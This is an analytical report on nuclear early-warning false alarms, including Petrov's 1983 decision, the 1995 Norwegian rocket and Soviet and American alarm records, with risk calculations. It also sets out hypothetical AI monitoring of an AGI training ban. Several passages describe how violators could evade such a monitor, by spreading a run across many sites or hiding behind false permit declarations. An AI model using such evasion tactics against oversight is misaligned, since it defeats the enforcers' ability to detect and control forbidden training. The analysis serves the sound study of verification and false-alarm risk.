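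### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

In the popular account, Petrov withheld the warning from his superiors, and the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if he had passed it on. The BBC article begins with this version and calls his decision a breach of his instructions, but later says that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also says that he decided not to report the warning.

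The story is now a standard example in arguments about military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents Petrov as disobeying a procedure that required him to notify leaders so that they could launch a counterattack, and asks whether AI systems controlling dangerous weapons could permit such disobedience. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on much the same account.

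Podvig disputes almost all of this. The alarm appears to have travelled automatically through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. He was therefore advising people who already had the warning. Petrov's own recollections support this, suggesting that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

Podvig thinks the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov's help. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and the people who operated the system knew it was unreliable. Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." Even if the leaders had believed the alarm, they would probably have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command and waiting for nuclear explosions.

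An earlier false alarm supports his view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was demonstrating the system to a visiting Party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it only about seven minutes before the supposed impact, yet nobody activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

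Blair took the opposite view. He said that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate if their officers had told them an attack was under way. He thought the whole Soviet system was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it", and that the alarm was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war.

The destruction of the airliner only weeks before gives his argument some support, because frightened officers in a hurry had made a lethal mistake. Soviet controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft, confused it with the airliner, and ordered a pilot to fire even though he had reported flashing lights. But the preliminary command, unlike a local air-defence operation, needed the agreement of the national leadership.

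The two men disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed alarm, and Petrov's actual report does not resolve the disagreement. The best evidence would be the General Staff's log for that night, which would show how the duty officer classified the alarm, whether he began to call the leadership, and whether he had stopped taking it seriously before Petrov telephoned. The written rules for validating an alarm would also help, especially if they required radar confirmation before anyone contacted the General Secretary. Russia's mission to the United Nations claimed in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons always required confirmation from several systems, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

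Records of Soviet leadership exercises would most directly test Blair's claim. If they showed that leaders regularly practised launching on satellite data alone, before any explosion, the false alarm would look far more dangerous. None of these records seem to be public. Podvig says that documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents is virtually nonexistent and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

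For now Podvig has the better case, because the Soviet procedure was designed for delay and an alarm in 1978 went just as far without a launch. Blair may still be right that a confirmation from Petrov would have made the situation much more dangerous. Petrov's superiors would have had a computer warning and an expert telling them to believe it, and the command system technically allowed a launch before any explosion. Petrov deserves credit for a correct report under great pressure, but the evidence falls well short of showing that he was the only obstacle to war.

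### The investigation and Petrov's treatment

The alarm was serious enough for the military to set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. The commission reportedly found that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. According to a semi-official Russian history, the minister then spoke sternly with the system's chief designer.

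Petrov said his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, which never came. After intense questioning, he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat and blame human error for the faults of a system that had entered service too early. He moved to another post, retired early and later had a nervous breakdown.

Petrov told the Moscow News in 2004 that he went unrewarded because, if the army had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the people who had developed the system at a cost of billions. This is his own interpretation, but it's plausible, because an officer who correctly rejects an alarm is also reporting a defect in an expensive machine, and its designers may be more powerful than the officer.

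Petrov kept silent for ten years, and the story became public only in the 1990s, when the retired general Yuri Votintsev described it in his memoirs. The engineers dealt with the fault fairly quickly, using the satellite over the Atlantic and changing the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. The Soviet military learned how to avoid this particular error, but its officers could reasonably have concluded that passing an alarm on was safer than questioning it.

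### Whether a program could have known what Petrov knew

Oko's algorithm tested whether a point of light resembled a rocket motor. Petrov also considered whether an American attack would consist of only five missiles, and took the number as a reason to doubt the alarm. The algorithm had no equivalent test. It apparently used its count of launches only to grade the threat, so each new reflection made the alarm more serious, until "launch" became "missile strike".

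This part of his knowledge would have been easy to program. Chatham House accepts that designers could include the expected number of missiles in a warning algorithm. A rule might mark any attack of fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful and require radar confirmation before raising the alert. Engineers could also have predicted the reflection, since they knew the positions of the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields in advance. They could have programmed the software to treat signals as unreliable during the few minutes when all three lined up.

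Nobody had done this because nobody had foreseen the problem. Chatham House argues that programmers cannot include every possible outcome, and that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. Petrov had not foreseen the reflection either and did not know what had caused the alarm, but he only had to notice that the situation as a whole did not make sense. That judgment is much harder to write as a rule, although a general instruction to distrust surprising output from a new system might cover some of it.

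A modern AI system might do better than Oko by learning from examples. *Out of the Loop Again* describes the optimists' argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, partly because it can process large amounts of data quickly. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years of observations of sunlight, clouds and other natural events since the false alarm. These would be well suited to training a system to recognise reflections, but they would include no nuclear attacks. Its criteria for identifying a real attack would still come from someone's assumptions about what the enemy planned to do.

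Learning from data could also make the system harder for its operators to doubt. Petrov was suspicious of the "highest" rating because he knew roughly how the software had arrived at it. If the rating had come from a large neural network, an engineer in his position would have known less about how it was produced and had less basis for questioning it.

Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles was also dangerous, because a real attack could have been small. Blair (2014) describes declassified American studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Blair thought both countries were easy to decapitate in this way. If the United States had fired five missiles at the Soviet command system, an officer following Petrov's rule would have dismissed the attack as a false alarm. Oko was also poorly suited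 to catching such an attack, since Podvig judges that it could detect a massive attack but not reliably detect individual launches.

Petrov's rule was fairly safe to use because the Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the losses would have been terrible, but the Soviet Union would still have had another chance to respond.

The extension to a ban on AGI is not in the cited sources, but the problem would be similar. Suppose an AI monitor reports a forbidden training run spread across 40 small data centres. An experienced reviewer might know that large training runs normally use one big cluster with very fast connections between the chips, and that the monitor has been in service for only nine months. The reviewer would then have good reason to suspect a false alarm. The monitor's designers could, and probably should, add the same knowledge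 to its software.

A violator could learn the rule too, and might spread the run across 40 sites because reviewers would find that implausible. The enforcers would also have seen very few confirmed violations, so they would have little evidence of what a real one looks like. A reviewer who sees an unusual pattern therefore has good reason to withhold force but little reason to close the case. The reviewer could reject the monitor's conclusion and still send inspectors to several of the sites. Inspections would take longer than Petrov had, but they would not depend on guessing correctly how a violator would behave.

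## The Norwegian rocket of 1995 and other harmless activity mistaken for attack

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket climbing from northern Norway. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but the Russians wrongly treated it as a possible attack. No missile had been launched when Petrov rejected a satellite alarm in 1983, whereas this rocket was real and the radar tracked it correctly. A more accurate radar would not have shown the Russians what the rocket was for.

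The 1995 Norwegian rocket launch is more useful as an example of how a harmless, publicly announced activity can set off an alarm than as an example of a near miss. Many writers call it one of the closest approaches to nuclear war, largely because President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but he probably hadn't.

### The launch from Andøya

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, 21 metres long. Podvig writes that it flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the radar near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. It fell into the sea off Spitsbergen after 23 minutes. Norway had already launched about 600 research rockets, but this one was much bigger.

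The Black Brant weighed about six tons, while a Trident II, the American submarine-launched missile, weighs nearly 60, so the Nuclear Museum's description of them as roughly the same size is misleading. The rocket's flight path was probably a better reason for suspicion. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects Western and Russian accounts of the incident, quotes a Russian military newspaper as saying that the path resembled a Trident's. The newspaper added that such a missile could explode high in the atmosphere and temporarily blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

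Petrov had reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles, but that argument was less reassuring here, because a single missile that could not destroy Russia's silos might still hide others that could. The radar crew could test this theory quickly. Once the rocket's last engine had burned out, they could calculate where it would land. An officer later told the newspaper Izvestia that it was heading for Spitsbergen and required "no extraordinary actions".

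Satellites can provide another check by showing whether more missiles are following the first. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that in three of four serious false alarms, the deciding evidence was that satellites did not confirm the warning.

### The notice that went astray

Norway had tried hard to avoid surprising anyone. *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report by Higgins from the following week, describes a note that the Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent to every embassy in Oslo a month before the launch. The note listed three rockets that would fly between 15 January and 10 February. The Norwegians also posted a notice on the international network for airlines and air-traffic controllers. On the day of the launch, they broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies, and a Russian scientist was at the range.

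Podvig thinks the radar operators, and maybe the early-warning command centre, most likely never received the notice. It might not have helped them much anyway. It listed the areas of sea where the stages would fall, which was useful to ships, but not how high the rocket would go or that it was much larger than its predecessors, so an officer who had read it could still have expected a small rocket. The notice also stated that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no reason to notice if it went missing in Moscow.

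Apparently nobody in Russia telephoned the range during the flight to ask what the rocket was. The range's director heard about the alarm only after an afternoon report from the Russian news agency Interfax that air defences had shot down an intruding rocket. Interfax withdrew the story within an hour, and Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have shot anything down. The Oslo Nuclear Project, which has built a teaching exercise from Norwegian archives, describes the Norwegian authorities as shocked by the report.

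### Whether Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal

The day after the launch, Yeltsin told journalists that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. The suitcase was his Cheget, one of the portable terminals through which Russian leaders could authorise the preliminary command. He said it had instantly linked him with the defence minister and the generals, and that they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end".

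The story has become more dramatic in Western accounts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and that Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says in a short history that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch.

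Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal that day. Part of his evidence comes from an oral-history workshop on the incident, described in a 2015 report by the international-relations scholar Benoît Pelopidas. Citing that report, Podvig writes that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January. He accepts, again from the workshop, that word of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow, and he told Russia Matters that the centre was probably the early-warning army's.

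Podvig also cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Blair usually saw more danger in false alarms than Podvig did, so he had no obvious reason to play this one down.

Yeltsin's description fits a demonstration given after the flight fairly well. The flight lasted 23 minutes, so he could have watched it live from the beginning only if he had joined the call almost at lift-off. He also boasted that the military had known the rocket's speed, path and landing point within a minute, which, if true, gave them little reason to call him.

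Yeltsin had a motive to embellish the story. The Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested within days that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. Izvestia later reported that the forces running the warning system wanted to show him their value because the missile forces were trying to take over the system.

However, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system, up to and including Yeltsin's briefcase. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, written ten years after the incident, likewise says that the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command, though officials had never disclosed the details. But Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, and even he reported that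 officers lowered the alert within minutes and that it apparently never reached the launch crews. The briefcase could also have received an automatic signal without Yeltsin holding a conference.

Podvig has the better case, although it depends heavily on people's memories and on the lack of confirmation from insiders. A log of the leadership's communications network for that morning would largely settle the question. The danger was limited even if the leaders did confer. Under the standard procedure, they could at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions, and there is no account of them issuing it. Podvig rated the incident's seriousness at about three out of ten.

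### Soviet alarms caused by the Soviet Union's own activity

In some earlier alarms, the warning system's own staff failed to pass on the news. According to Podvig, the false alarm about a Chinese attack in January 1978 came from a radar commander's unannounced demonstration for a visiting Party official. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, says it happened at the Irkutsk radar site at 9:08 in the morning, while the staff were still preparing for the visit. The list gives few sources, so Podvig's version is probably more reliable.

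That alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In Blair's American timeline, the president must decide roughly ten minutes before impact, so a country that relied on launch on warning might have fired before it learned that the supposed attack was a demonstration.

In March 1979, a crew at the early-warning command post was checking a reserve computer, which was receiving a reference trajectory for calibration, the path of a missile from an American base to a Soviet city. The crew switched the computer to combat mode without confirming that the trajectory had been disconnected, and the computer processed it as a real missile. Test data produced a similar false attack on NORAD's screens that November. Podvig writes that the March alarm did not activate the procedure for a retaliatory launch, but neither he nor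 the list records how far the alarm spread or who cancelled it.

The list also includes two cases closer to the Norwegian one, because missiles had actually flown. On 30 July 1978, the Irkutsk radar detected a Chinese test aimed at the Taklamakan Desert, inside China. To save computer memory, programmers had stored a simplified outline of the protected territory that did not match the actual border. The program announced a missile attack, then corrected itself after 25 seconds. In September 1985, the Soviet Union tested one of its own missiles on an unusually high path that reached 4,000 kilometres. An algorithm meant to recognise Soviet missiles failed, and a radar site in Kazakhstan generated a warning.

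Better radar would not have prevented any of these alarms. In 1978 the commander knew about the demonstration, and in 1985 the missile designers knew about the test, but that knowledge did not reach the person or program interpreting the data.

People also make this kind of mistake. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, but two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. The study is a reason to doubt that experience alone enables officials to interpret an ambiguous report correctly, although it did not test radar crews during an alarm.

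### Notification after 1995

Russian and Norwegian diplomats met twice and agreed to treat the incident as a misunderstanding that should not happen again. Norway then changed its notification procedures, according to Podvig. In January 1999 it notified Russia before launching another research rocket. Russian sensors detected the rocket, and a spokesman for the missile forces announced the same day that its path posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

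This is encouraging but limited evidence, because hundreds of rockets had also flown from Andøya without trouble before 1995. A launch that looked unlike any before it, or a rocket that left its planned path, would be a harder test of the new procedure. The spaceport now rehearses the second case. High North News' *Andøya Spaceport* explains that the Foreign Ministry would be told first and would handle further notification, while others would warn aircraft, all through public channels.

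Advance notice cannot cover accidents, so governments also need a way to ask and answer questions during an alarm. The superpowers had recognised this by 1976, when they agreed on a system of urgent "NUCFLASH" messages about nuclear incidents. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes these messages as published for the first time.

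### A lawful computing run that looks forbidden

The nuclear sources do not discuss a ban on AGI, but its enforcers could easily make the same mistake. They would search for large numbers of chips working together for days, and a lawful scientific project might use chips in exactly that way.

Suppose the ban prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations but allows exceptions for specialised scientific models. A medical institute gets a permit to train a model of protein structures on 8,000 chips and declares the run three weeks in advance. The permit office files the declaration but forgets to send it to the AI monitor's operators. When the run begins, the monitor correctly reports that 8,000 chips are training a large model with no permit on record. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the run will pass the limit after about 87 hours.

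An autonomous enforcement system with these records might cut the power immediately. A more precise electricity meter would only improve its estimate of the number of chips. Even a sensor that could distinguish training from other computing would still indicate a violation, since the institute really is training a model. Inspecting the data and code might reveal the model's purpose, but the system still wouldn't have the permit, which is held in another office.

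If the rules require the monitor's operators to ask first, one of them can telephone the institute, get the permit number and check it with the permit office, since a violator could lie about having a permit. Even if this took 12 hours, more than three days would remain before the run passed the limit. If nobody answered within a day, the operators could pause the run and send an inspector.

The declaration should work better than Norway's note did. The permit office should send it directly to the monitor's operators, and the run should not be allowed to start until they confirm they have received it. The declaration should also say what is unusual about the project, for instance that it uses ten times as many chips as any previous run at the institute.

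Declarations would also give violators a way to hide. A company could declare a protein model and train a forbidden one, and operators who expected a large run might be slower to question it. Inspectors would have to check a sample of declared runs, including some that had raised no alarm. The deadline for an answer would have to be shorter for a run that could pass the limit in hours, and a violator who knew the deadline could keep training until then.

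## How error rates add up in a monitoring and enforcement system

If violations of a ban on AGI were rare, a monitor would flag many innocent sites, such as a medical institute that had mislaid its permit. Nobody has built such a monitor, so the figures for the ban are hypothetical, but the method of combining them is standard. The nuclear record supplies some real figures, but they provide little evidence about the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

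### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that *v* violations occur each year and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of them. It also makes *n* checks of innocent sites each year, and a fraction *f* of those checks produce a false alarm. Then:

Share of alarms that are real = *vd* ÷ (*vd* + *nf*)

A monitor that checks 10,000 sites once a day makes 3.65 million checks a year. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the monitor will raise 3.65 false alarms a year. If one real violation occurs each decade and the monitor catches 90 per cent of violations, it will raise 0.09 real alarms a year. Only about 2.4 per cent of alarms would be real. An autonomous system that acted on every alarm would shut down a compliant site about every 100 days and a violating one about every 11 years.

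A site that the monitor flags is almost certainly innocent, even though the monitor's maker could truthfully say that it clears 99.9999 per cent of innocent sites. An official might wrongly conclude from that figure that a flagged site is almost certainly guilty.

Air-traffic control has a similar problem with false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that a West African control system produced 315 warnings of possible collisions over 11 months, and that experts judged 313 of them to be false.

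The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often violations occur, which is the hardest of these numbers to know. About 20 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be real if there were one violation a year, but only 0.25 per cent if there were one a century. A ban that deterred nearly everyone would therefore make each alarm less likely to be real.

### Two sensors and a shared mistake

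The operators could require a second sensor, such as an electricity meter, to confirm an alarm before anyone acted. If it confirmed 90 per cent of real alarms and 0.1 per cent of false ones, real alarms would fall slightly, to 0.081 a year, and false alarms would fall a thousandfold, to 0.00365 a year. About 96 per cent of confirmed alarms would then be real.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, one fault misleads several supposedly independent checks at once. In June 1980, for example, a single faulty chip caused screens at three command centres to show missiles that did not exist. A mislaid permit could similarly lead the enforcers of a ban to mistake a legal training run for an illegal one, because neither the chip monitor nor the electricity meter could show that the run was legal.

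If only 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that deceives both sensors, the share of confirmed alarms that are real falls to about 67 per cent:

| | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms a year | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| False alarms a year | 3.65 | 0.00365 | 0.040 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2.4% | 96% | 67% |
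| Average time between false alarms | 100 days | 274 years | 25 years |
| Violations missed | 10% | 19% | 19% |

A better electricity meter would hardly help. Even if it never confirmed a false alarm by coincidence, false alarms with a shared cause would remain, and the proportion of alarms that were real would rise only from 67 to 69 per cent. The designers would do better to look for anything that both sensors depend on, including the permit records.

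A crisis can also weaken the requirement for two sensors. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of how NORAD assessed warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general judgement of whether an attack was likely), and any two of these justified high confidence. In a tense period, the intelligence could already point to an attack, so one false alarm from a satellite might have been enough to justify high confidence. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained failure as a sign of attack.

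If the enforcers of a ban adopted a similar rule, suspicion of a country would take the place of the second sensor. The share of alarms that were real would remain only 2.4 per cent unless violations became more common. Even if violations became ten times as common, the share would be only about 20 per cent.

### How sure to be before acting

The right level of confidence depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the harm of acting against an innocent site, and *B* the harm averted by acting against a guilty one. Acting has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is better than doing nothing when the benefit is larger, which happens when:

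*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

If a missed violation and a wrongful shutdown are equally bad, acting on an alarm makes sense only if the alarm is more likely real than false. If a missed violation is nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is real is enough. The single sensor's alarms are real 2.4 per cent of the time, so acting on one makes sense only if a missed violation is more than about 41 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown.

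Many supporters of a ban would say that *B* is far larger than that, since they fear human extinction, while a wrongful shutdown might cost a company a few million dollars. If *B* were 1,000 times *C*, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and the enforcers should act on every alarm from the single sensor, even though they would shut down about 40 innocent sites for each guilty one.

This is a serious argument for acting on weak evidence, but a much weaker one for acting without human approval, because the alternative to acting now is usually to act a little later. Suppose an official could settle the question in an hour, and the delay would give a violator a 1 per cent chance of copying the model to a hidden site. Acting immediately would avert only 1 per cent of *B*, or ten times *C*. Skipping the official would then be justified only if the probability of a real violation were above 1 ÷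 11, or about 9 per cent, and after an alarm from the single sensor it would be well below that.

The harm from a wrongful action also depends on what the system does. Cutting the power for an hour does little harm, but a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and *C* might then be as large as *B*. Repeated mistakes could drive governments out of the agreement, so the tenth wrongful shutdown might do more harm than the first.

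Launch on warning requires near certainty that the attack is real. The harm from acting on a false alarm, *C*, is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. The benefit of acting on a real warning, *B*, is mainly the value of using silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Launching those missiles would not stop the warheads already on their way.

### Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed violations

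Suppose the monitor gives each site a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off. Lawful sites mostly score low and violators mostly score high, but the two groups overlap because some lawful projects look odd and some violators are careful. Raising the cut-off therefore reduces false alarms but lets more violators through.

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, one can calculate the exchange. For simplicity, each violation here gets a single score:

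| False alarms per million checks | False alarms a year | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 380 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.65 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.365 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.0365 | 66% |

A detector that uses better information can reduce both kinds of error, because it more clearly separates what it should flag from what it shouldn't. Once the detector is built, its operators can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. American warning officers faced the same tradeoff with infrared satellites. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing a launch and swamping the system with irrelevant detections "a continuing problem".

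Some evidence supports accepting more false alarms when they do little harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of pilots, found that they complied less with a warning system as its false alerts increased. But systems that tended to miss dangers appeared to cause problems too, and a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved the pilots' accuracy. A pilot can check a false alert and carry on flying, whereas an autonomous enforcement system would already have acted on it. This favours a sensitive monitor followed by a much stricter test before anyone uses force.

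The stricter test will miss more violations if its reviewers see almost only false alarms. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* reports that analysts in these conditions develop a "no threat" bias. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the real alarms, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of violations would lead to action against only 45 per cent.

### The record of American display conferences

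Hart and Goldwater's figures add up to 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Only 147 of these, or about 4 per cent, concerned a possible threat to North America. Four led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a launch.

The longer record, from 1977 to 1983, is similar. Barrett and colleagues use annual figures that range from 43 to 255 display conferences. These apparently count only possible threats, since one of them, 78, matches the senators' total for such cases in 1979. The seven figures add up to 999 display conferences, and the same data imply six threat assessment conferences.

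These numbers are good evidence that officers could reject ordinary false alarms, but much weaker evidence that they could reject unusual ones. Even if each threat assessment conference had a 39 per cent chance of eventually involving the president, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the six did. The record also gives no direct evidence of whether the officers would have recognised a real attack, because none occurred. A monitor for a rarely broken ban would have the same gap in its record, and its operators could fill part of that gap only by staging violations.

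### What sixty years without a mistaken launch can prove

If the risk of a mistaken launch is *r* in every year, and the years are independent, the probability of 60 years without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>60</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 4.9 per cent. Sixty years without a mistaken launch therefore rule out only annual risks above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of years gives approximately the same limit.

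The cryptographer Martin Hellman, who tries to estimate the risk of nuclear war only to the nearest factor of ten, thinks that even 10 per cent a year is "almost surely too high". The record of years without nuclear war is much less useful for distinguishing among lower risks. A country with an annual risk of 1 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of getting through 60 years without one, and a country with a risk of 0.1 per cent would have a 94 per cent chance. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the annual risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

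The years also differed. Leaders are probably more likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis, and Hellman's estimates imply between one and three serious American–Soviet crises in 50 years. If nearly all the danger was in those crises, the quiet years between them provide little evidence about the risk. Three crises without a mistaken launch would be consistent with a risk of up to 63 per cent per crisis, at the same level of confidence.

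Survivorship also makes the record hard to interpret, because a nuclear war might have killed the people who would now be studying it. Of 1,000 possible histories with an annual risk of 3 per cent, about 160 would reach the sixtieth year without a war, and analysts in all of them would see a perfect record. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, about 940 would reach that year without a war. A perfect record is thus more common where the risk is low, but philosophers disagree about how far survivors can use their own survival as evidence. The effect is easy to exaggerate here, because a mistaken launch would probably have left some historians alive to count it.

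A more ordinary kind of selection affects the list of known incidents. Barrett and colleagues write that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, despite the lack of documents. People are also more likely to talk about a mistake that somebody caught than a fault that went unnoticed and happened to do no harm.

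### Models of accidental nuclear war

When a disaster has never happened, analysts can estimate its probability by combining the probabilities of each step towards it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman notes that engineers already do this for nuclear power and spaceflight, but sees significant challenges in applying the method to nuclear deterrence. One early attempt was *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a master's thesis by Marsh, an American naval officer who modelled the missile warning system after the false alarms of 1978 to 1980.

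Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, thought that missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack. They saw evidence that both superpowers believed they would have to adopt launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur in about half of all long crises.

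The figure is alarming, but it applies only to a long crisis under launch on warning. It also measures how often an alarm would be severe enough for a launch, and leaders might still refuse to fire. If such a crisis occurs once in 50 years and leaders would fire in response to half of these alarms, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year.

Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that NORAD had hundreds of false alarms a year and, on average, one extremely serious one. If one serious alarm occurred at random each year, it would have an 8 per cent chance of falling within a 30-day crisis. The much higher estimate depends on less serious alarms also becoming dangerous when officers cannot dismiss them in time.

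Barrett and colleagues built on this work with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a disaster. In their model, false alarms arrive at random, officers fail to dismiss some of them, and leaders sometimes launch in response. During a crisis, an unresolved alarm from only one kind of sensor can reach the leaders. The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that resembles an attack by the other country.

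Their main inputs were the American false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 and a crisis probability of between 0 and 6 per cent a year, with 2 per cent the most likely value. Each crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days. They assumed that Russian systems worked much like American ones, then ran the model 10,000 times with different values drawn from the ranges:

| Annual probability of a mistaken American or Russian launch | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
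|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number. Some of their inputs probably overstate the risk, but the model leaves out many ways the systems could fail.

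Decision time is one of the most important inputs. In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues estimate that the average time to resolve an ordinary alarm is most likely 3.5 minutes. On their assumption about how these times vary, only about one alarm in 300 would still be unresolved after 20 minutes, roughly the time they allow American leaders facing land-based missiles under launch on warning. They allow about 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles, and 40 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved by then. At the average American rate for those years, a 30-day crisis would produce about 12 alarms. If all 12 looked like submarine attacks, officers would fail to resolve nearly five in time.

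The probability that leaders would launch is much closer to a guess. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible, then adjusted for one case in which leaders considered a launch and refused, which gave an average of one in three. That case was the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal at all during the alarm, so this near miss may never have happened. Without it, the average would be one in two.

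Reducing false alarms also helps less than one might expect. In the model, each false alarm that officers reject is evidence that they will reject the next one, so fewer false alarms mean less evidence that the officers can be trusted. This is partly an effect of the statistical method, but the problem is also real because people who rarely see an alarm get little practice at dismissing one.

The comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than the totals. If both countries moved their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If each country instead took its missiles off alert half the time, without the other knowing when, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent.

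Neither model covers every way a nuclear war could start. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, describes 14 scenarios, which also include deliberate first strikes and the escalation of conventional wars.

### Whether complex systems must eventually fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and failures spread too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

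Scott Sagan tested Perrow's account against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with a more optimistic theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very reliably if they make safety a priority, train constantly and have backups. Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than the optimistic theory would suggest, and concluded that Perrow's account fitted the history better. He also found that military organisations often learned poorly from accidents, because the people involved had reasons to hide their mistakes.

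The false alarms of June 1980 illustrate Perrow's argument. Podvig writes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that the test message NORAD used to check its lines was a clever feature that introduced a new point of failure.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais was far more sceptical of such incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He reviewed the supposed close calls since 1945 and concluded that the world had rarely, if ever, been as close to nuclear war as people claim. He thought cautious leaders and effective controls explained the absence of nuclear use better than luck did.

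Tertrais is persuasive about most individual false alarms, such as those of June 1980, when several safeguards remained. The future risk depends on whether such safeguards would fail independently. Suppose that three of them stand between a false alarm and a launch, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a launch. Now suppose that fear and haste make each safeguard fail half the time during crises, which occupy 1 per cent of the time. One false alarm in eight during a crisis would then lead to a launch. The overall risk would more than double, and over half of it would come from crises.

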